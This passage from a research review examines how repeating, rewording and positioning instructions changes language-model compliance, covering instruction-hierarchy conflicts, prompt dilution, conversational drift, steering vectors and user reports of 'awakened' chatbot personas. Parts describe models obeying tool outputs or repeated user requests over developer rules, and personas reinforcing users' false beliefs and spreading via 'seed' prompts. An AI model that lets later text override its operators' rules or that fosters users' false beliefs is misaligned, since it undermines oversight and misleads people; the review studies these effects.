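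In another experiment, Mittal tested the effect of the closing reminder by using prompts that contained one to five formatting rules, with or without that final sentence. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. In individual conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts, so much of that spread could be chance.

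When Mittal added one math problem, compliance with a rule to end on a certain phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in the other two models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and did not fall in the others. A model can apply a ban on commas at every token, but it can write a closing phrase only at the end of its response. Reminders might therefore help most with instructions that the model must carry out late in its response, but Mittal tested only six prompts per type of rule and did not report the reminder's effect for each type.

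### Wording, position and length

Rewording an instruction can change compliance more than repeating it does. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The table shows how often the models complied with four versions of the same requirement, where N is a number.

| Instruction | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9 |
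| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8 |

The best and worst wordings differ by 21 points, about seven times the gain from Lavrenko's second copy. That ratio exaggerates the contrast because Lavrenko's models already complied about 90% of the time and had little room to improve. The odds were 2.4 times as high with the best wording as with the worst, while the second copy multiplied them by 1.5. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would require one experiment that varies both the wording and the number of copies.

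Negative wording isn't always worse. In a larger set of models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain positive version. The third instruction in the table contains no negation but did almost as badly as the fourth, perhaps because its number comes at the end.

The length of a configuration file and the position of a simple rule within it had no detectable effect on whether coding agents followed the rule. Many of these agents, which write and edit software, read a configuration file with the project's conventions at the start of each session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with Claude models and used this file to tell the agent to begin every function with a certain comment. The study varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule within it, spread the project's instructions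 over several files, and added a second file with a rule against comments inside functions.

The evidence against an effect is strongest for length and the contradictory rule, where the data were 10 to 20 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. For position and the number of files, the study only failed to find a difference. The task mattered much more, with a gap of 26 points between two of the coding tasks. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven.

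McMillan did not vary the number of copies, but the result for the contradictory rule shows that a conflict doesn't always weaken an instruction. One possible reason is that the file included a purpose for the comment, an internal audit system, while the opposing rule stated only a general preference for clean code.

### When instructions conflict

Current models differ widely in how well they follow the instruction hierarchy. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, and compliance with the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's request over a tool's output in 69.6%. Models that did well in one kind of conflict didn't always do well in the other.

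The content of the instruction also mattered. In conflicts between the system message and the user, models were worst at respecting limits on which tools they could call. In conflicts between the user and a tool's output, they were better at protecting private information and refusing unauthorized actions than at keeping to the user's task and format. Emphasizing a rule with firmer wording or a warning helped some models but not others.

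A benchmark of this kind can't show why an instruction wins. A system message usually comes first, has its own role marker and reads like a policy, and any of these could affect the result. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by delivering the same instructions in different ways to 14 open-weight models. Their tasks included choosing a tool, naming a file and formatting text, with up to five conflicting instructions. The table gives the range of win rates in each model family, as percentages of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

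| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System or developer instruction beats a later one | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| First of two instructions in one message wins | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two instructions in separate messages wins | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |

The Qwen models usually followed a later instruction from a user, a tool or a saved note instead of the system instruction. The gpt-oss models usually followed the developer message, which fits their training to rank it above user messages. They also left some tasks undone. If those replies count as failures, the smaller model followed the developer instruction only 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

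In the other two rows, the first of two conflicting instructions nearly always had the advantage when both were in one message, but often lost it when each had its own message. An extra copy of an instruction could therefore have opposite effects depending on where it goes, even if the number of copies has no effect of its own.

The system role could even be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved tools or files, an opening instruction won less often in the system or developer message than the same text did with a label in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The role marker may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message.

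Stating the priorities in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models that the lowest number wins. Reasoning usually helped. With it, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed this rule in 95% of replies, up from 76%. But no model kept even two ranks in order reliably, meaning in at least 95% of usable replies. The models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies.

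Repeated text can override an instruction without being an instruction itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models acting as agents that retry the same failed tool call. The probability of another attempt was about 28 times as high after two identical failures as after one, and about 56 times as high after three. A system instruction not to repeat failed calls made no significant difference. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure stopped the repetition completely under greedy decoding. This fits contextual entrainment, since the models could copy the failed call's wording even though it had no authority.

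A user may also repeat, over several turns, a request that conflicts with the system message. Each repetition adds a copy to the context, and that copy is also the most recent message. If the model eventually complies, the cause could be the number of requests or the position of the last one. McCauley and colleagues used tasks with a single user turn, and each of Laddha and colleagues' trials was a single task, so neither study can separate these causes. Yang and colleagues included conversations with several turns when they tested a method that trains models on decisions from their weighting program. The method improved performance under conflict, but this doesn't show the effect of the number of requests.

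### How models represent the conflict

A model that ignores a system instruction might not have registered the conflict at all, or it might represent the conflict internally and still follow the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, investigated this with 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. They tested each rule alone, then one rule in the system message against the other in the user message, and finally both in the user message. Their measure of the system message's authority is

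$$SAD = SCR_C - D_{\text{first}},$$

where $SCR_C$ is the share of responses that follow the system's rule in a conflict, and $D_{\text{first}}$ is the share that follow the same rule when it comes first in a user message that contains both. A positive value means that the system role helps the rule win.

The values for eight models were:

| Model | SAD |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
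| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26, −0.29 |

The value near zero for Gemma-3-27B makes sense because its chat format has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. In the models with negative values, a rule did worse in the system message than at the start of the user message. Laddha and colleagues' finding that models favor the first instruction in a message may partly explain this, since the comparison also changes whether the two rules are in the same message.

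Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's rule in only 10% of conflicts. Simple classifiers, called probes, used the model's activations just before its response to predict which side would win. The best probe was right 97% of the time, after correcting for how often each side won. A classifier that knew only which rules were in conflict and how the prompt phrased them reached 80%, so the activations contain information beyond these features.

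Reading this information is easier than using it to control the model. In a test with four of the conflicts, averaging one probe from each conflict and adding the resulting vector to the residual stream raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system's rule from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vector that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 15.6%. With a third vector, 27.6% of responses appeared to follow the system's rule, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the feature the probe found.

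Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared the system role with a claim of majority support as signs of which rule matters more. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B two incompatible rules. Some prompts split the rules between the system and the user, while others had the user's message present one as the majority's choice and the other as the minority's. Zeng calculated how much each rule's tokens contributed to the logit of the response's first token. The two contributions had opposite signs in 25.6% of system-user conflicts and 16.4% of majority-minority conflicts. The system's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of system-user conflicts, while the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of majority-minority conflicts.

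By this measure, the model detected conflicts with the system message more often but was much less likely to favor the side with authority. One sentence about a majority had more influence than the system role. The measure covers only attention's direct contribution to one token, so it may miss much of how the model resolves conflicts.

Zeng also tried to make the model follow system instructions more closely by adding a vector derived from the prompts about majorities. On a question about China's capital, the vector shortened answers whether the system or the user requested brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of which role gives the instruction, but a vector that only shortens answers would produce the same result.

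### Does higher compliance mean higher priority?

The findings on duplication invite a simple argument: repetition raises compliance, so it raises priority. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- Repeating an instruction makes a model follow it more often.
- It does so by giving the instruction more influence relative to other text.
- An instruction with more influence wins more conflicts.
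- An instruction that wins more conflicts has higher priority.

In Lavrenko's experiment, repeating an instruction raised compliance on average. The gain was small, depended on placement, and nearly vanished after the second copy. More copies also led to more premature answers. Repetition therefore raises compliance for some instructions in some positions, but not for all.

Repeating an instruction may improve compliance without making the instruction any stronger against a conflicting one. Repeating a whole prompt, for example, can improve answers while leaving each part's share of attention roughly unchanged. If the instruction is repeated after the question, the second copy can attend to the question, which may help the model work out how the eight steps apply to it.

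Some evidence suggests that repeating an instruction could help it win a conflict with another. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, moving the system or developer instruction after the conflicting one raised its win rate by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 in gpt-oss. Position can therefore affect which instruction wins, and the number of copies might too. Repetition has a similar effect when models choose between sources, where a claim repeated in a second table from the same social media account could outweigh a government's table. But models aren't trained to rank those sources as strictly as they rank system and user messages.

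How often a model follows an instruction on its own poorly predicts whether it will follow that instruction over a conflicting one. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them followed the rules at least 94% of the time when each rule appeared alone. When the rules conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system instruction ranged from 10% to 96%. A rise in compliance from 90% to 93% in an experiment without a conflict is therefore almost no evidence of which instruction would win if two conflicted.

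The last premise confuses what a model does with what it should do. If a model follows a user's tenth request against the developer's rule, it has made an error, because the developer's rule still has higher authority. Someone could reply that only behavior matters in practice and define priority as the share of conflicts an instruction wins. That definition is reasonable, but it turns the argument into an empirical claim that repeating an instruction makes it win more conflicts, which results on compliance alone can't establish.

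### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies varies both the number of copies and the role of the conflicting instructions. Lavrenko placed copies in both the system and user messages, but no instruction opposed them. Laddha and colleagues included trials in which a larger group of agreeing sources conflicted with a smaller group, but agreement between a user, a tool and a saved note is different from one user repeating a request.

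A suitable experiment would use pairs of harmless, conflicting rules that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. One rule would go in the system message and the other in the user message, starting with one copy of each and then testing every combination of one, two, four and eight copies. The experimenters would also swap the rules between the two messages, so that a model's general preference for prose couldn't be mistaken for a tendency to follow the system message. They would add neutral text to keep the prompts equally long and vary only the earlier copies of each rule, leaving the last copy in the same place, so that effects of length or recency couldn't be mistaken for effects of repetition.

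Let $p$ be the share of responses that follow the system's rule, among those that follow exactly one of the two. With $n_S$ copies of that rule and $n_U$ copies of the user's, a simple model of the result is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_2\frac{n_S}{n_U}.$$

Here $a$ is the system rule's advantage when both rules have the same number of copies, and $b$ is the change in log-odds each time the ratio of copies doubles. The experimenters would then put both sets of rules in the user message, in the same order, and estimate $a$ and $b$ again. The change in $a$ would measure the effect of the system role, and the change in $b$ would show whether role alters the effect of repetition.

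If $b$ is zero, repetition doesn't affect which instruction wins. If $b$ is positive and the same in both arrangements, extra copies add influence regardless of role. A model with a strict hierarchy would follow the system's rule almost every time, however many times each rule appears. Estimating the effect of repetition separately for the system's rule and the user's would also show whether it helps only one of them.

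The size of $b$ would matter to developers who repeat their own instructions. In Lavrenko's results, adding a second copy raised the log-odds of compliance by about 0.39. If a doubling had the same effect in a conflict, a system rule that won 40% of the time with one copy would win about half the time with two. A rule that won only 10% of the time would need about 50 copies to reach half. That estimate assumes that the benefit continues with every doubling, which Lavrenko's results with three copies make doubtful.

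The experiment would need about 4,400 independent responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points near a win rate of 50%. Comparing the same questions across conditions could reduce that number. The experimenters should also repeat the test with paraphrases instead of exact copies. An effect that persists with paraphrases would suggest that the model responds to the repeated request itself, while one that requires identical wording would point to copying.

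## How far repetition can steer a long conversation

An instruction at the start of a conversation competes with more text as the conversation grows. If a chatbot told to answer in French slips back into English after ten replies, the obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction. Whether that works depends on steerability, which is how far and how predictably someone can move a model's behavior in an intended direction. Target movement is the change in the intended behavior, such as the share of replies in French. Side effects are changes in anything else, such as accuracy. An intervention is predictable if the person using it can forecast both before trying it.

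### Prompt dilution

If every token received the same attention, a 200-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 2,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token context. This is prompt dilution, the decline in an early prompt's direct influence as later text takes a growing share of attention. A second copy of the prompt would raise its total share at 20,000 tokens to about 2%. Restoring the share to 10% would take eleven copies in total, and keeping it there would take another copy for every 1,800 tokens of new text.

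Real attention departs from this calculation because heads score tokens by content and position. A head can attend strongly to an old instruction when the instruction applies and ignore it the rest of the time. Other heads put much of their attention on the first token, which serves as an attention sink. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. On average, it fell in inverse proportion to the length of the text, as in the calculation, but it varied by about 30% above and below that trend.

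### Instruction drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how chatbots lose track of their instructions. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced the message it had received with a fixed question, and a program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the average score fell substantially within eight rounds, a decline they call instruction drift.

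The chatbot also gradually came to follow its partner's instruction, which never appeared in its context. It could only have picked this up from the partner's messages, each of which was a new example of following it.

The researchers suspected that the system prompt's share of attention shrinks as the conversation grows, so they tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would have declined smoothly across turns. They explain the pattern using a simplified transformer, in which the model's own words stay close to the prompt in the space of internal representations, while the other speaker's words add new directions. The drop in attention coincided with the drift, but this doesn't prove that it caused the drift.

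They then compared two remedies. One repeated the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, split-softmax, directly increases the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Both remedies improved adherence, but stronger versions lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Split-softmax took up no space in the context window and, for the same loss of accuracy, improved adherence at least as much as repetition overall. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later.

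These models are several generations old, so the size of their drift is weak evidence of how much current chatbots drift. But a test that measured only adherence would have missed the side effect, a loss of accuracy.

### What hidden states retain of a prompt

A drop in adherence can't show whether a model has lost the prompt or is responding to what came after it, because two different prompts soon lead to two different conversations. Xiang solved this by holding the later text fixed. Two prompts $x$ and $x'$, which might differ in one word or in language, precede the same human-written text $c$. The measurement compares the residual stream at layer $l$ after $t$ tokens of that text:

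$$\Delta_l(t) = h_l(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_l(x \circ c,\, t)$$

Here $\circ$ means that one text follows the other. The text after the prompt is identical, so any difference must come from the prompt. Xiang averaged the difference over several later texts to isolate the part that doesn't depend on them, and found that this part shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$.

In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so ten times as much text left 20% to 28% of the difference. Dilution alone would make $\alpha$ equal to 1 and leave 10%. In untrained networks with the same architecture, $\alpha$ was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so training makes the difference fade faster. Bigger changes to the prompt left bigger differences, but the differences faded at about the same rate whether the prompts differed by a single word or were unrelated sentences.

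The prompt's trace fades more slowly than it would from dilution alone because later tokens relay it. A token that has attended to the prompt carries some information about it, and the tokens after it can attend to that token instead of the prompt. In an untrained Pythia model, relayed information made up 73% to 97% of the remaining difference in the layers after the first, and it faded very slowly. Training weakens this relay within about the first billion tokens.

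Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference in the last layer of a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens:

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The theorem neither explains the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 nor conflicts with them. The constant $C_L$ is so large that the limit is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token assigns. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, $g$ is typically 17 or 18, so $e^{g}$ is more than ten million. For a 30-token prompt, the text would have to be far longer than 300 million tokens, while the experiments used about 2,000 at most.

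The measurements come from base models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Training on conversations could change the rate, since it rewards a model for following a system prompt many turns later.

### Influence carried by the text

In a real conversation the later text isn't fixed, so a prompt can also influence it through what the model has already written in response. Xiang tested this by letting models write freely and training a classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a single word, in phrasing or in genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance is 50%.

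The prompt's language must have survived mainly because each new sentence followed others in the same language. The hidden states do not explain this difference, since the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word when the later text was fixed. Even so, 4 to 11 of every 32 texts by the Qwen model switched languages. The accuracies are rough because the test covered only three pairs of prompts for each kind of change.

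The distinction matters for deciding which instructions to repeat. When a model is told to reply in French, each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French, so the replies partly serve as reminders. But a customer-service bot that has to mention a deadline whenever someone asks about refunds may write fifty messages before the instruction applies, and none of those messages will contain an example of it being followed. A reminder would probably help more in the second case, though none of these experiments compared the two. Earlier replies can also work against an instruction, because a single English reply becomes an example for the next.

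### Paying more attention to the prompt

If dilution weakens an instruction, raising its attention scores should strengthen it. Xiang added a bonus to the score of each prompt token,

$$s \ln\frac{q+1}{P},$$

where $q$ is the current position and $s$ sets the strength. Since adding $\ln n$ to a score acts like $n$ equal copies, the bonus imitates repetition without adding any text. For a 200-token prompt and a 20,000-token context, $s = 0.5$ is equivalent to ten copies.

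In Pythia-160m, a bonus of this strength lowered $\alpha$ in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.48, so the prompt faded more slowly. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2.6%. An equally strong bonus for other early text lowered $\alpha$ only to 0.63, so the effect came mostly from attention to the prompt itself.

The effect on behavior could be large. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of texts entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% with $s = 0.5$. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus. But the share of this larger model's texts that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This happened partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and it filled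 the space with comments.

Xiang also ran eight-turn conversations in which replies could end naturally. Without a bonus, 25 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. That rose to 29 with the stronger of two bonuses that grew with the length of the text, and to 28 with a constant bonus of the same average strength. With so few conversations, these gains could be chance, and they give no reason to prefer a growing bonus to a constant one. Comments about the instruction did not increase in later turns.

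The tests suggest that giving an instruction a larger share of attention can by itself improve compliance. Repeating the instruction would also increase its share of attention, but it would add words for the model to imitate, so the side effects could be different.

### Reminders during a conversation

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested reminders in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. A model played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. At each turn, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same goal and conversation.

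The reminders lowered the average divergence by 7.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5% in Qwen2-7B and 11.8% in Llama-3.1-70B. Another model rated how well each reply suited the customer and the goal, and its ratings rose by 0.47, 0.52 and 0.74 points respectively on a five-point scale. The experiment didn't test a neutral message at the same turns, so it can't separate the effect of restating the goal from the effect of adding any message.

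Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They fitted a straight line, $a + bD_t$, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, $D_{t+1} - D_t$. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall, and the estimated stable level is $-a/b$, where the line crosses zero. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 in Llama-3.1-70B, although the researchers describe the downward shift as consistent.

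A negative slope is weak evidence that anything pulls a model back towards its goal. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, $b$ would be about −1, because a lower value would normally follow an unusually high one. Three of the six fitted slopes are between −0.96 and −1.05. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44, which would make each deviation from the stable level about 1.4 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

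Divergence from GPT-4.1 didn't keep growing over the short conversations in the study. This doesn't contradict the drift that Li and colleagues found in 2024, because they scored adherence to an instruction. Divergence from GPT-4.1 can stay flat if both models drift in the same direction, for example because both have the same earlier mistakes in their context.

### Restating a request that arrives in pieces

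People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated this by splitting tasks into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. A math problem might begin with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mention that he can make 20 snowballs an hour. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once.

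They also tested two ways of restating the pieces on two models and four kinds of task. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces restated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
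| One piece per turn, all pieces restated once at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss in GPT-4o-mini and 18% in GPT-4o. Restating everything once at the end recovered about half. The last message contained every piece in both cases, and restating at every turn produced more copies, so neither missing information nor a lack of copies can explain why it recovered less. The final restatement probably did better partly because it came in an additional turn, which gave the model another attempt at the task. A final restatement is hard to use in practice because a program can't know which message will be the user's last.

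The more useful comparison is between the second and last rows of the table. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list of pieces in a new conversation and 76.6 when it received them again at the end of an existing conversation. The 14-point difference probably comes from the text in between. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their own wrong answers. Restating the request adds a correct statement of what the user wants, but leaves the wrong answers in the context.

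### Removing the model's own replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a model's earlier replies improves its last one, using the same kind of task on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

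Short replies also make the context shorter, which reduces dilution and could itself explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the improvement was 0.068 with these long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. Repeating a meaningless word many times therefore did no more harm than including it once, and the improvement apparently came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening the context.

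The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and counted any success, so this figure overstates the method's reliability. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing. To remove only harmful replies, a program would need to recognize them in advance.

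Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations, where users change the subject and ask about earlier answers. In one, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code when its old reply was left out of the context, but with the reply included, it carried over a setting that didn't suit the new method and introduced a bug.

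Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the most recent exchange, often produced answers that GPT-5 judged to be as good as those produced with the full history. These versions used about an eighth of the context. Removing all replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing everything before the current message lowered it substantially. About 36% of the user's later messages made sense without any earlier text, which helps explain why so much of the history was unnecessary.

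Shortening the history also counters dilution. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, cutting a 20,000-token context to 2,500 tokens would raise a 200-token prompt's share of attention from 1% to 8%. Reaching 8% by repetition would take about nine copies of the prompt and make the context longer.

### A formula for steering with examples

None of these experiments yields a rule for how much repetition changes a model's behavior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave models up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the models were to answer the next question in character. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. The vector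 was the average difference between the activations for answers that fit the character and those for answers that didn't.

Their belief-dynamics model treats each example as evidence about which character the model should adopt. If $p$ is the probability of an answer in character, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering vector. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ convert steering and examples into log-odds. The exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to Xiang's, makes each further example count for less. "Belief" means only the probability that the formula assigns to a character.

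For example, suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives the probability of an in-character answer without steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 81 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Steering has the same effect on the log-odds at every point, but its effect on the probability is largest near the middle of the curve. It also changes how many examples the model needs to reach 50%:

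$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the table, this number falls from 36 to 16. The formula therefore describes how a small change to the prompt or steering vector can suddenly change the behavior of a model that had seemed unaffected.

The formula fits the data well. In Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and results for three other models were similar. But the researchers had to fit the four constants to many measurements of the same model and character, so these results don't show that anyone could forecast the effect for a new instruction. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, and a particular set may do better or worse.

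The pattern held only up to a certain steering strength, which differed between characters. Beyond that strength, the probability moved towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Do copies count as examples?

The formula isn't a reliable way to calculate how many times to repeat an instruction, because $N$ counts examples that the researchers drew at random from a large set of questions, each followed by an answer in character. A reader learns more about a character from nine different answers than from one answer pasted nine times. But the derivation treats every answer as additional evidence, with a discount that depends only on the total number, so the formula doesn't account for whether two examples are the same. The researchers also never tested copies in their experiments.

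Other experiments with repeated text give mixed support for the formula. It is compatible with the near-certain copying that Yan and colleagues found after repeating a sentence. But it can't account for the decline that Wang found when models had to use a repeated noun in a new sentence, because with $\gamma$ above zero and $\alpha$ below 1 it can only rise with $N$. If a model treats many copies as a sign of a list or a glitch, we would expect it to continue the repetition, but would have no reason to expect it to behave differently on a new question.

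A repeated instruction differs even more from what the researchers tested, because it describes a behavior without demonstrating it. In Lavrenko's experiment, a second copy of the instruction improved compliance and a third added almost nothing, so the results show no sign of evidence accumulating steadily over many repetitions.

In a long conversation, the model's own replies resemble the formula's examples more than a repeated instruction does. Twenty different replies in French, for instance, are twenty examples of answering in French. If they work like the examples in the experiment, getting the first few replies to follow the instruction could matter more than repeating it later. This is a hypothesis, because Bigelow and colleagues wrote the examples into the prompt and made them all consistent, while a real conversation can contain lapses.

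To test this directly, researchers could fit the formula using different examples, then give the model a few of them several times each and ask a new question. With the constants from the table, 36 different examples give a probability of 50%. If copies count fully, four examples given nine times each should also give 50%. If only different examples count, the probability should be 1.8%, as it is for four examples given once. A result between these two would show how many different examples the copies are equivalent to, and a result below 1.8% would mean that the copies had weakened the effect.

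## Claims that repetition changes a model lastingly

Repeated text can influence a language model for as long as it stays in the context. Some people make a stronger claim, that repeating a phrase in conversation leaves a trace in the model, so that the phrase returns in later sessions where nobody has mentioned it. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights before the conversation and $\theta'$ its weights afterwards. If $w$ is the phrase and $q$ is everything the model reads in the later session, the claim is that

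$$P_{\theta'}(w \mid q) > P_{\theta}(w \mid q),$$

where $q$ contains neither the phrase nor any other text from the first conversation. This condition is easy to miss, because a chat service can add text to $q$ that the user doesn't see. The phrase may then return although the model itself hasn't changed.

### Users who say they awakened a persona

The best-known claims of this kind come from people who say they "awakened" a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a manual search of hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From early April 2025, many users of ChatGPT-4o reported that an entity had "emerged" in their conversations. They often named it, posted manifestos it had written and called themselves and the entity a "dyad". Spirals and recursion came up so often that Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

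Some users describe the experience as a close bond. One user quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* compares the AI to "a prosthesis for your brain". Others have become critical. In *The AI parasitism* (2026), a user who had built an elaborate philosophical framework with a chatbot ticks off a list of warning signs, such as nested "fractal" layers and Sun and Moon symbols.

Lopez considers most of these relationships harmful because the personas reinforce false beliefs, but also describes many as benign. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison with parasites leaves out the users' reasons, because someone who believes that a sentient being needs help has an ordinary motive for spreading its messages. *Dialectic or Spiral?* (2025), a reply from the perspective of people who enter such partnerships deliberately, defends them as a source of creativity and reflection but warns of dependency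 and a distorted sense of identity.

Users' methods suggest that text carries the personas from one session to the next. Users write "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona, and "spores", files that define a particular persona so that it can reappear. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half of them worked. Users also move personas to models from other companies. A pasted description can carry a persona from GPT-4o to DeepSeek's model, which a change in GPT-4o's weights could not do.

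A persona can also seem to return because the model produces similar characters for many people. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, and suspected a leak or theft. Lopez takes this as evidence that the themes arose independently. A user who sees the model bring up spirals again in a new session could likewise mistake a general tendency of the model for an effect of an earlier conversation.

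### What could carry an effect into a new session

A standard transformer's predictions depend only on its weights and its context. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and a new session starts without the old context. Repetition can therefore have a lasting effect only if some other process adds text to the new context or changes the weights.

Large chat services normally run the same weights for many users at once. If one person's conversation changed those weights, the repeated phrase should also become more likely in other users' conversations. An effect that appears in only one account suggests that something stored with that account is causing it.

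### Memory, files and retrieved text

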